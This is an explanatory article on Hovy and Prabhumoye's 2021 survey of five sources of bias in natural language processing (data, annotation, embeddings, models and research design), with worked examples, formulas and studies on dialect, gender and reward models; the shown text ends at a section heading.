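# Hovy and Prabhumoye's "Five Sources of Bias in Natural Language Processing"

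## What does the survey mean by bias, and where did its five sources come from?

*Five sources of bias in natural language processing* is a survey article that Dirk Hovy and Shrimai Prabhumoye published in *Language and Linguistics Compass* in 2021. It examines how natural language processing (NLP) systems, which analyse, translate or produce human language, come to work worse or give skewed results for people of a particular age, gender, ethnicity or other social group. Hovy was then in the marketing department of Bocconi University in Milan, and Prabhumoye was in the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They thought much recent work had described bias or set it in a larger context. They wanted to give researchers a "simple, actionable summary" that listed five places where bias can get into a system, with countermeasures for each.

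The article opens in London in 1878, when candles and gas lamps lit the city. Electricity made it brighter, but the power plants polluted the air and warmed the climate, which people who wanted light presumably weren't thinking about. Hovy and Prabhumoye see NLP in a similar position and write that "the age of academic innocence is over". Researchers used to work on toy problems, with too little data and computing power for their systems to affect anyone's life. By 2021, organisations were using NLP for hiring, detecting abuse on social media and assessing mental health.

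Some of the resulting harm is easy to notice, as when a voice assistant cannot understand a speaker's dialect and produces nothing. More often, a system works slightly worse for some people than for others, and no single user can tell because the difference only appears when someone compares groups. The survey therefore needs a definition of bias that applies to groups of people rather than to individual mistakes.

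### The pipeline

The survey arranges its sources of bias along the pipeline, the sequence of steps from choosing texts to using the finished system. These steps are easy to follow in a supervised system, which learns from examples labeled with the right answers. For example, a company might want a program to sort job applications into "invite" and "decline".

| Step | Source | Named bias | How it could enter the hiring program |
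|---|---|---|---|
| Staff collect old applications | Data | Selection bias | Most of the old applicants were men, and the new ones are not |
| Recruiters mark each application "invite" or "decline" | Annotation | Label bias | Recruiters mark down applicants whose style of writing is unfamiliar to them |
| Software turns the words into lists of numbers, called embeddings | Input representations | Semantic bias | The numbers for "engineer" lie closer to those for "he" than to those for "she" |
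| A learning algorithm finds patterns that predict the recruiters' marks | Models | Overamplification | A small gap between groups in the marks becomes a larger gap in the predictions |
| The team decides what to build, in which language and with which data | Research design | Design bias | The team works only on English because English data is at hand |

The team's research design choices shape all the other steps, so research design is not a step in the same sense. The sources also overlap in practice. Hovy and Prabhumoye warn that selection bias and label bias usually interact and can be hard to tell apart. If the program does badly on applications from women, the training data may have included too few of them, recruiters may have misjudged the ones it did include, or both.

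The survey's reason for sorting bias by source comes from an earlier paper, *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019), which Hovy wrote with two researchers at Stony Brook University. It criticized earlier studies for each tackling one bias in isolation, often without making clear where that bias arose. A remedy for one kind of bias often does nothing for another, and a remedy that treats only the symptom leaves the source in place, so the next team has to find it again.

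### Predictive bias and its two forms

In a survey without formulas, Hovy and Prabhumoye describe bias in one sentence as a mismatch between the ideal and actual distributions of labels and user attributes in the training and application of a system. They refer to Shah and colleagues for the definition, who call it "predictive bias", a term from educational testing. Swinton (1981), in *Predictive Bias in Graduate Admissions Tests*, used the term for a test that gives systematically different predictions for subgroups that are identical on the outcome it is supposed to predict. Shah and colleagues replaced "test" with "predictive model" and extended the definition to cover continuous attributes, such as age, as well as group membership. They then split predictive bias into two measurable forms, either of which is enough for a system to count as biased.

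An *outcome disparity* exists when

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Here Y is the outcome of interest (in the example, "invite" or "decline"), Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the system's prediction of it, and A is a human attribute such as gender. The upright bar means "given". Q is the distribution the system produces, and P is the *ideal distribution*, the spread of outcomes that the designers decide the system should reflect. The sign between the two sides means "is dissimilar to". The whole expression means that predictions for people with attribute A are spread differently from how they should be.

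Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the company, and the designers have decided that the program should invite 30 per cent of each group. It invites 30 men and 18 women. The predicted and ideal probabilities match for men, but for women Q(Ŷ = invite | A = woman) is 0.18 and P(Y = invite | A = woman) is 0.30, so there is an outcome disparity. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring such gaps as twice the difference between the logarithms of the ideal and predicted probabilities. With natural logarithms, the gap is 0 for men and about 1.02 for women.

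An *error disparity* exists when

Q(ε | A_i) ≁ Q(ε | A_j)

Epsilon (ε) is the error, |Y − Ŷ|, the distance between the true answer Y and the prediction Ŷ. For a yes-or-no decision, it is 0 when the system is right and 1 when it is wrong. A_i and A_j are two values of the same attribute, such as "man" and "woman". The condition holds when the distribution of errors differs between the two groups.

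Suppose the company repairs its program so that it invites 30 men and 30 women, as the designers wished, and that 30 people in each group are suitable. Of the 30 men invited, 27 are suitable, so the program wrongly invites three men and wrongly declines three, making six errors in 100. Of the 30 women invited, only 18 are suitable, so it wrongly invites twelve and wrongly declines twelve, making 24 errors in 100. The outcome disparity is gone, but a company that checked only its invitation rates would miss the difference in error rates: Q(ε = 1 | A = man) is 0.06 and Q(ε = 1 | A = woman) is 0.24.

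### Why someone has to choose the ideal

The definition depends heavily on P, and data alone can't determine what P should be. If the company had always invited 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, and it took that record as its ideal, the first version of the program, with its 30 men and 18 women, would show no outcome disparity. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that choosing P is difficult. The real distribution in a population may not be available. Where researchers do know it, most people may not consider it ideal, as with the share of women in computer science. People may also disagree on moral grounds. In that last case, Shah and colleagues advise agreeing on a direction instead of a target, for example moving towards an even split of "he" and "she" in sentences about computer scientists.

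Error disparity always uses the same benchmark, equal error for everyone, but it depends on Y, the "true" answers, which come from annotators in most supervised systems. If recruiters undervalue women when they decide who is suitable, a program that copies their decisions faithfully will score as accurate for both men and women. Someone must also choose the attribute A. Shah and colleagues point out that any model that makes errors will show disparities along some human attribute, and that nobody can list in advance all the attributes that will matter. They give handedness as a hypothetical example.

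Under this definition, whether a system is biased also depends on how it is used. A system has a source population, the people whose texts it was trained on, and a target population, the people it will serve. Suppose developers train a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, on newspaper articles from the 1980s. The tagger may be about equally accurate for every journalist in the newspaper's archive, but on social media it may be much less accurate for teenagers than for their grandparents. The same program would then have a predictive bias in the second use but not the first. Swinton had made this point about admissions tests: "the same instrument may be biased in one application, but unbiased in another." Developers commonly test a system on a random part of their data that they held back from training. Because that part comes from the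 same population as the training data, a good score is weak evidence about how the system will perform for anyone else.

Hovy and Prabhumoye add that bias "per se" is neither good nor bad, and they compare it to a prior in Bayesian statistics. A prior, written P(X), is the expectation or base rate that someone holds about X before seeing further evidence, and it is hard to get through an ordinary day without one. (This P is a probability, unrelated to the ideal distribution above.) The article's example "That was a sick performance!" shows how a prior can go wrong. The sentence probably expresses disgust if an octogenarian says it and approval if a teenager does. A system that starts by assuming "sick" is negative has a sensible prior for older writers. This becomes a problem when the system keeps that assumption despite contrary evidence, or when someone applies it to writers for whom it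 was never meant. Shah and colleagues give an example of a deliberate difference, in which a dialogue system for elderly people might well work differently from one for teenagers.

The survey shifts between two meanings of "bias". One is a prior, which can be harmless. The other is predictive bias, which the formulas define as a departure from what the designers wanted or from equal accuracy, so it is always a fault at least by that standard. The claim that bias is neutral holds only for priors.

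### From three sources to five

The list grew over about five years, mostly in Hovy's papers and talks. It began with a position paper on ethics, *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, in which Hovy and Spruit (2016) reported that a search of the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic" had found three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. They named three sources of trouble, each with its own effect, and mentioned annotators only in passing. Data leads to exclusion, where a system works poorly for people missing from its training texts. Modelling leads to overgeneralization, where a system makes a confident guess when no answer would have been better, such as emailing someone on their 30th birthday to congratulate them on retiring. Research design leads to over- and underexposure, where researchers study some topics, groups and languages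 heavily and neglect others.

Annotation seems to have joined the list by September 2017, when Hovy spoke at an Alan Turing Institute workshop in London. Class Central's catalogue entry for the video, *Reading Between the Lines*, lists chapters on selection, annotation, model and design bias. The slides in *Hidden Biases*, from a lecture Hovy gave in Heidelberg in 2019, have the same four parts. They already include stereotypes in word embeddings, but in the part on data. The divisions varied even within this lecture. In the abstract, Hovy grouped selection bias and label bias as two kinds of bias "stemming from data", while the slides gave annotation its own part.

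The 2020 conference paper by Shah and colleagues also lists four origins, but a different set: selection bias, label bias, semantic bias and overamplification. Shah and colleagues give embeddings their own entry, semantic bias, arguing that developers often download them ready-made, without access to the texts behind them, and that the skew lies in how words occur together as well as in who wrote the texts. The entry for models, overamplification, now covers the exaggeration of differences already present in the data instead of overgeneralization. The paper omits research design, although it cites the 2016 list that included it. A likely reason is that the paper ties each origin to a definite point in the pipeline, and a decision to study English rather than Yoruba has no such point.

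Research design was back on the list by January 2020. In *Hidden Biases*, a Cambridge seminar that month, Hovy (2020) listed all five biases that the survey would later name, and he used the same abstract in Edinburgh the next day. In October he spoke at Cambridge again, by video. In the abstract of that talk, *Five Sources of Biases and Ethical Issues in NLP*, Hovy (2020) credits the 2016 and 2020 papers. The five biases are the four origins from the 2020 paper plus research design from the 2016 paper. He groups them under three headings, with selection, label and semantic bias as "bias stemming from data", followed by bias from models and bias from design.

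In the 2021 article, Hovy and Prabhumoye gave data, annotation and input representations a section each, which turned three headings into five. The biases were the same as in the talk, so the number five reflects a decision about how finely to divide them. There is a practical case for the finer division, because the three sources need different remedies. Collecting more applications from women would not correct the recruiters' marks, and neither collecting applications nor correcting marks would repair embeddings that the company had downloaded. Hovy's later slides, *Five Sources of Biases in NLP*, show all five sources in the pipeline diagram, but the closing table of problems and countermeasures has four rows and omits embeddings.

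## How do data and annotation introduce bias, and what can be done?

### Newspaper taggers and other people's language

Many of the part-of-speech taggers in use in 2021 were trained on newspaper articles from the 1980s and 1990s, such as those in the *Wall Street Journal* and, for German, the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. Hovy and Prabhumoye describe the typical writers of these articles as white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men. A tagger learns from hand-labelled examples which words tend to be nouns or verbs and which kinds of word tend to follow each other. If all the examples come from one group of writers, the tagger learns only that group's habits, and it may mislabel a word when a teenager uses it in a new way or when it wasn't in the examples.

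This is selection bias: the people whose texts the developers collected differ from the people the system will serve. Shah and colleagues write it as

Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t)

where A is again a human attribute, and s and t mark the source and target populations. Hovy and Anders Søgaard, then colleagues at the University of Copenhagen, first documented the effect in *Tagging performance correlates with author age* (2015). Shah and colleagues call it the "Wall Street Journal effect" and expect errors to rise as authors become less like the newspaper's average writer. The survey reports significantly lower accuracy for people under 35. It adds that a large part of the world's population is under 30, so these taggers will serve their users less and less well.

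In *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) tested three taggers on African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. They searched Twitter for spellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "brotha" and "nuffin", and for the standard spellings of the same words. A professional annotator tagged 100 sentences with the dialect spellings and 100 without, and the researchers compared the taggers' output with those labels.

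| Tagger | Built for | Accuracy with dialect spellings | Accuracy without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Newswire | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 points |
| GATE | Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 points |
| ARK | Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 points |

The Stanford tagger mistagged about a quarter of the words even in the comparison tweets, so some of its errors came from Twitter language in general, and the dialect spellings added more. The taggers adapted to Twitter lost far less accuracy on the dialect, which suggests that the training texts matter more than any inherent difficulty in the dialect. Typical mistakes were tagging "brotha" as an adverb, a verb or a foreign word, and "gimme" as a particle.

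The test was small and relied on one annotator. The researchers picked the tweets by spelling, so the test measures trouble with unusual spelling as much as trouble with a dialect. Some of the writers may not have spoken the dialect, since about one in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter quoted or discussed the word.

### Documenting, collecting and reweighting

The simplest countermeasure in the survey is a *data statement*, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018. It is a written account of how a dataset's makers chose the texts, whose language the texts contain and how annotators labelled them. A developer who read one for the newspaper articles would know to test the tagger before using it on teenagers' posts. Shah and colleagues concede that data statements do not directly reduce bias, but the statements do help later researchers trace a problem that the dataset's makers had no reason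 to look for.

Developers can also collect more texts from the people they missed. The survey's example is a gender-balanced dataset that Webster and colleagues released in 2018 for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word like "she" refers to. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples, takes less work. From "He is a surgeon", a program can make "She is a surgeon" and add it to the training data. This works for gender because only a few words need to change, but no similar swap would make a 60-year-old's prose read like a teenager's.

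If no new texts are available, developers can rebalance the ones they have. Hovy and Prabhumoye recommend *post-stratification*, which they describe as down-sampling, or discarding texts from over-represented groups. Shah and colleagues distinguish post-stratification from down-sampling and group it with reweighting, which keeps every text but makes some count more than others. This is also the term's usual meaning in survey statistics. Down-sampling leaves less data than reweighting does.

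Suppose a team has 80 texts by older authors and 20 by younger ones, and wants the two groups to count equally. Down-sampling keeps all 20 younger texts and a random 20 of the older ones, so the team throws away 60 texts. For reweighting, the team divides each group's target share by its share of the sample:

- older authors: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- younger authors: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The 80 older texts now count as 50 (80 × 0.625), and so do the 20 younger ones (20 × 2.5). Unequal weights have a cost, though, because the result leans heavily on a few texts. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

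100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

| Method | Older texts kept | Younger texts kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Reweighting | 80, each counting 0.625 | 20, each counting 2.5 | 64 |

An average over the 100 weighted texts is about as precise as an average over 64 equally weighted ones, if the texts vary about as much in both age groups. This figure is only a rough guide for a trained model. Reweighting does better here, but each younger text now has four times the influence of an older one, so a single mislabelled or unusual younger text can distort the results more. Neither method adds any younger authors, and both require the team to know the authors' ages.

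Balancing can also create a new problem. Shah and colleagues describe a researcher who balances a collection of positive and negative texts by age. If the under-represented age group wrote mostly positive texts, balancing changes the share of positive labels, and a model may learn to use signs of age as evidence of a positive opinion. They point to early attempts to distinguish post-traumatic stress disorder from depression in social media posts, where the models mainly captured differences in age and gender.

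Even a well-balanced dataset goes out of date as language changes, so the survey treats this work as something to repeat for as long as the dataset is in use.

### Careless annotators and honest disagreement

A perfectly representative collection can still have bad labels. Label bias exists when

Q(Y_s | A_s) ≁ P(Y_s | A_s)

which means that the labels in the source data, for people with attribute A, are spread differently from the ideal distribution. The survey describes several ways this can happen, and they call for different remedies.

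Some annotators are bored, distracted or lazy and choose wrong labels. A team can deal with this by having several people label each text and combining their answers with an annotation model, such as MACE (Hovy et al., 2013). These models give each annotator a confidence score and give more weight to labels from the more reliable ones.

A simplified calculation shows why this can beat a majority vote. Suppose annotator A is right nine times in ten, and B and C are each right six times in ten. For one word, A chooses "noun" while B and C choose "verb". If these are the only two options, both equally likely beforehand, and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of "noun" are

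(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

A majority vote would have chosen "verb".

The calculation assumes that each word has one correct label. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that this is sometimes false, as with "social" in "social media". An annotator who sees "social media" as a fixed expression will label it a compound of two nouns, while one who still reads it as describing a kind of media will label "social" an adjective. Both analyses are valid, and each annotator will apply their own consistently.

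Suppose six of ten annotators tag "social" as an adjective and four tag it as a noun. A model like MACE treats every label as either correct or an error. If it chooses "adjective", it has to treat the other four annotators as less reliable, and it may then give them less weight on other words, where they may be right. More annotators would not help, because they would only increase the model's confidence in its mistake.

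For such cases the survey recommends using the disagreement in training, an approach that Barbara Plank, Hovy and Søgaard proposed in 2014. During training, a tagger predicts a label, compares it with the annotator's label and adjusts its internal numbers to improve. Under this approach the adjustment is smaller when people easily confuse the two labels, such as adjective and noun in "social media". If the tagger confuses a noun with a verb, which people rarely do, it makes the full adjustment. This makes the tagger less likely to commit to one label where competent people disagree. However, the method depends on visible disagreement, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the annotators share.

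### Annotators who misread a dialect

Annotators are likely to make the same mistakes when they do not know the norms of the people whose words they are judging. The survey's main evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). It studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had labelled for toxic language. In both, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic. The correlation was 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no linear relationship.

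Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5, probably because annotators had marked so many tweets in that dialect as offensive that a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the system favoured African American English.

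These correlations alone do not show that the annotators were at fault, since the tweets might really have differed in tone. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied what annotators knew about the same tweets. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the tweets in African American English.

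| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly affected whether workers found a tweet offensive themselves. Because the tweets were the same, the difference must come from the annotation. The experiment had no reference judgements from speakers of the dialect, so it does not establish which labels were right. About 75 per cent of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

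Hiring expert annotators is not enough to prevent bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in every dataset they tested. A classifier trained on one expert-labeled dataset flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist at almost twice the rate of tweets in white-aligned language. Ratings also vary with annotators' attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study led by Sap, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. For anti-Black language, scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, were closer to those annotators' ratings than to others'.

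Hovy and Prabhumoye see only two remedies for mismatched norms: choosing annotators who share the authors' norms, or training the ones available. Choosing such annotators is difficult on the usual crowdsourcing sites. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site that Sap and colleagues used for their experiment. Telling workers about a tweet's dialect is a very light form of training, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

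An annotation model is the wrong tool when most annotators misread a dialect in the same way. If only one annotator in five knows the dialect, the model is likely to rate that annotator as unreliable.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites both 2019 studies as evidence that automated moderation penalises dialect. It also cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

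### Bias in the instructions

Annotators also copy patterns from their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 benchmarks, standard tests of how well systems understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and other test items themselves, following instructions that included a few examples. On average, 72.7 per cent of a benchmark's examples followed the same word pattern, which recurred in about 60 per cent of what the workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, 36 per cent of the examples asked for a name in nearly the same words, as did almost 60 per cent of the collected questions. When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

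Narrow questions can make a system look better than it is. On DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, many questions began "How many yards" or "How many field goals". A model trained only on questions with that pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The gap disappeared with the full training set, which supports the recommendation to vary the samples and watch for repeated patterns during collection. The study also shows that replacing the annotators may achieve little if the instructions stay the same. It concerns wording and did not compare groups of people, so it does not show predictive bias in the survey's sense.

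### Web text and preference labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained on pretraining corpora, which are enormous collections of mostly web text. These corpora are far more varied than an old newspaper archive, but they still have selection bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 openly available corpora for African American English. The classifier identified it in 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in corpora meant for general use, and in about 0.0009 per cent of documents in a corpus restricted to educational pages.

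These numbers may still overstate how much of the dialect the corpora contain. Three native speakers checked a sample of documents from C4, a large web corpus. They found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent of the texts that the classifier had labelled with at least 90 per cent confidence. Others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. In the filtered version of C4, the speakers thought 51 per cent of the texts with such features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect, and about 12 per cent of all the documents identified in that version overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Reweighting would therefore give a model more advertising copy and song lyrics along with any everyday speech.

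Developers also filter web text to remove pages that are toxic, poorly written or in the wrong language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. Label bias can enter training data through these filters. If annotators mislabel a dialect as toxic, a filter trained on their labels can keep that dialect out of the next model's training text.

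The same study shows the limits of choosing annotators from the community that wrote the texts. The three native speakers agreed fairly well on whether a text showed features of the dialect, but little or not at all on whether it was appropriate for a model to produce or whether it reinforced stereotypes. The finding that about a quarter of the texts in filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes therefore depends heavily on who annotated them.

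Annotation is also used in a later stage of training, when people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score new answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and tested the models again. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave out a PIN for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

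All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its African American English translation, even when the prompt was in African American English. Awkward machine translation may explain this result, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one part of the translation method at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. However, those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, so they were a poor match for what reward models normally score.

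Mire and colleagues think the scarcity of African American English in preference data may partly explain the fall in accuracy, which would be a case of selection bias within the annotation stage. Adding more African American English to the data would not settle how a chatbot should reply. Mire and colleagues, like Deas and colleagues, cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which African American users preferred a chatbot that wrote in mainstream English to one that wrote in African American English. A team could reasonably aim for a system that understands both varieties equally well but imitates its users' dialect only if they want it to.

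## How do representations, models and research design introduce bias, and what can be done?

### Stereotypes in word embeddings

Even with balanced, well-labelled texts, a system can still acquire stereotypes through its embeddings, a problem called semantic bias. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers that act like coordinates. A program sets these numbers by predicting words in a large collection of texts from their neighbours and adjusting the numbers after each mistake. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so if people write about nurses in much the same way as they write about women, "nurse" ends up closer to "she" than to "he".

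An embedding can associate a word with one gender even when counts of adjacent words suggest the other. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse", since people tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. The embedding they studied still placed "nurse" closer to "female", because it draws on all the contexts that words share.

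That embedding came from Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's captures the relation between them, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 such pairs for "she" and "he" and had ten American crowdworkers rate each one. At least half of the workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

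To remove the stereotypes, they combined ten differences, such as "she" minus "he", into one *gender direction*, g. They then changed every word w that ought to be neutral:

w_new = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Here w·g is the amount of w that lies along the gender direction. The formula subtracts that part and rescales the rest to length 1. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both. This adjustment can also remove useful distinctions, because "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "to grandmother" does not.

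Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hides the bias. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, where 1 means identical, and each scores 0.3 on the gender direction, which puts both on the "she" side. Their shared gender part contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After the correction, their similarity is

(0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is almost as close to "receptionist" as before. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether a program could use these remaining similarities to recover a word's original gender association. They also tested GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender information in one number so that users could drop it.

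| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method: before → after | GN-GloVe: ordinary version → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Learn from 1,000 gendered words, then classify 4,000 others | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. These were the most strongly gendered words, so weaker associations may be harder to recover. Still, a hiring program could learn from such words to favour men without using "he" or "she".

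### The world as it is and as we want it

Hovy and Prabhumoye see the training objective of language models, predicting the next word, as a central cause of bias. They call this a descriptive view, rather than a normative view of how we would like the world to be.

Suppose 80 of 100 sentences beginning "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 20 with "he". Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2, the average penalty is 0.50. If it gives both words 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.8 for "she", even if its designers would prefer 0.5. The computational linguist Philip Resnik has since argued that language models cannot avoid bias.

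The descriptive view also describes only what people write, which can differ from how things are, as the example of "male nurse" shows. Hovy and Prabhumoye add that removing an association is not always useful. Social scientists, for example, use embeddings to study how attitudes have changed.

### Does bias in a pretrained model reach its applications?

Large language models compute a new set of numbers to represent a word in each context. Hovy and Prabhumoye expected these models to be even more prone to stereotypes because they learn from almost all of the available internet. Researchers disagree about whether those stereotypes predict unfairness in a finished application. Much seems to depend on how closely the application resembles the test used to detect the stereotypes.

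*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2020) compared stereotype scores for embeddings with unequal results in applications and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), used the same words for both measurements. It found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech.

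In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link in four large language models. They measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations for "he" than for "she", first from its plain next-word predictions and then when a prompt asked a multiple-choice question. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model, so the same occupations stayed skewed, but the skew could shrink. For Llama 3 70B, the average skew fell from 22.0 to 9.9 per cent. Both measurements used the same sentences, so the "application" was very close to the original test.

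The link was weak when the tasks differed more. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess the schooling of people with elite or common Chilean surnames. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 percentage points more probability on a high-status background for elite surnames, yet the surnames made practically no difference to its decisions. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With only eight models, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real link.

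In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether removing stereotypes would help, which correlations cannot show. They retrained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. Gaps between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, although many of the changes were small. In one of the exceptions, a gap in Llama's error rates on credit risk grew from 0.130 to 0.240.

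Reducing stereotypes in a pretrained model therefore seems worthwhile, but a developer still has to test the finished application. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives one reason why testing the pretrained model can mislead. Artificial test sentences signal a person's group strongly, while the texts people actually write usually signal it weakly.

### How models exaggerate a difference

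The 80 per cent in the nurse example becomes a bigger problem when a system has to choose one word. If it always picks the likelier one, it writes "she" in all 100 sentences. This is overamplification, which Shah and colleagues write as

Q(Ŷ_s | A_s) ≁ Q(Y_s | A_s) ∼ P(Y_t | A_t)

The right-hand part means that the labels in the training data match the ideal distribution, while the left-hand part means that the model's predictions still differ from those labels. A model can thus add bias even if the data and annotation have none.

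Training for accuracy encourages this. Suppose 66 of 100 cooking photographs show a woman, and a program cannot make out the person in any of them. If it always answers "woman", it is right 66 times. If it answers "woman" at random 66 per cent of the time, it is right about 55 times (0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55). A developer choosing between the two versions on accuracy would therefore keep the one that never predicts a man.

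In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in a program that labels who is doing what in a photograph. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the cooking pictures used for training, but in 16 per cent of the program's predictions for new pictures. Cooking was an extreme case, since the skew grew by 5 percentage points on average and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Shah and colleagues cite the same study for a rise from 58 to 63 per cent for women in kitchens, but that is not the example in the paper.

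As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions for all the new pictures together. For each activity, the predicted share of men had to be within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. Where it was not, the program shifted its scores away from the over-predicted gender and predicted again. This reduced amplification by 40.5 per cent, and accuracy fell only from 24.14 to 24.01 per cent. But men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. Even a perfect correction would have stopped near 33 per cent, because the method aims to match the training data.

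The same mechanism operates in current systems. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six decision models, which are language models that choose from a list of options so that other software can act on the choice. One task was to guess whether a girl or a boy had written a phrase that gave no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but 89 per cent of its top answers that named either were "girl".

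Machine translation can also change how a writer comes across. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, found that when Bing, DeepL and Google translated texts from five languages, they made the writers sound older and more male. In an example from Hovy's slides, half of the writers were men. A program that guesses gender from writing style judged 52 per cent of the original texts to be by men, and 65 per cent of the translations. The survey lists this under models, but the 2020 paper attributes it to demographic bias in the training data, so selection bias may be part of the cause.

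### Systems that always answer

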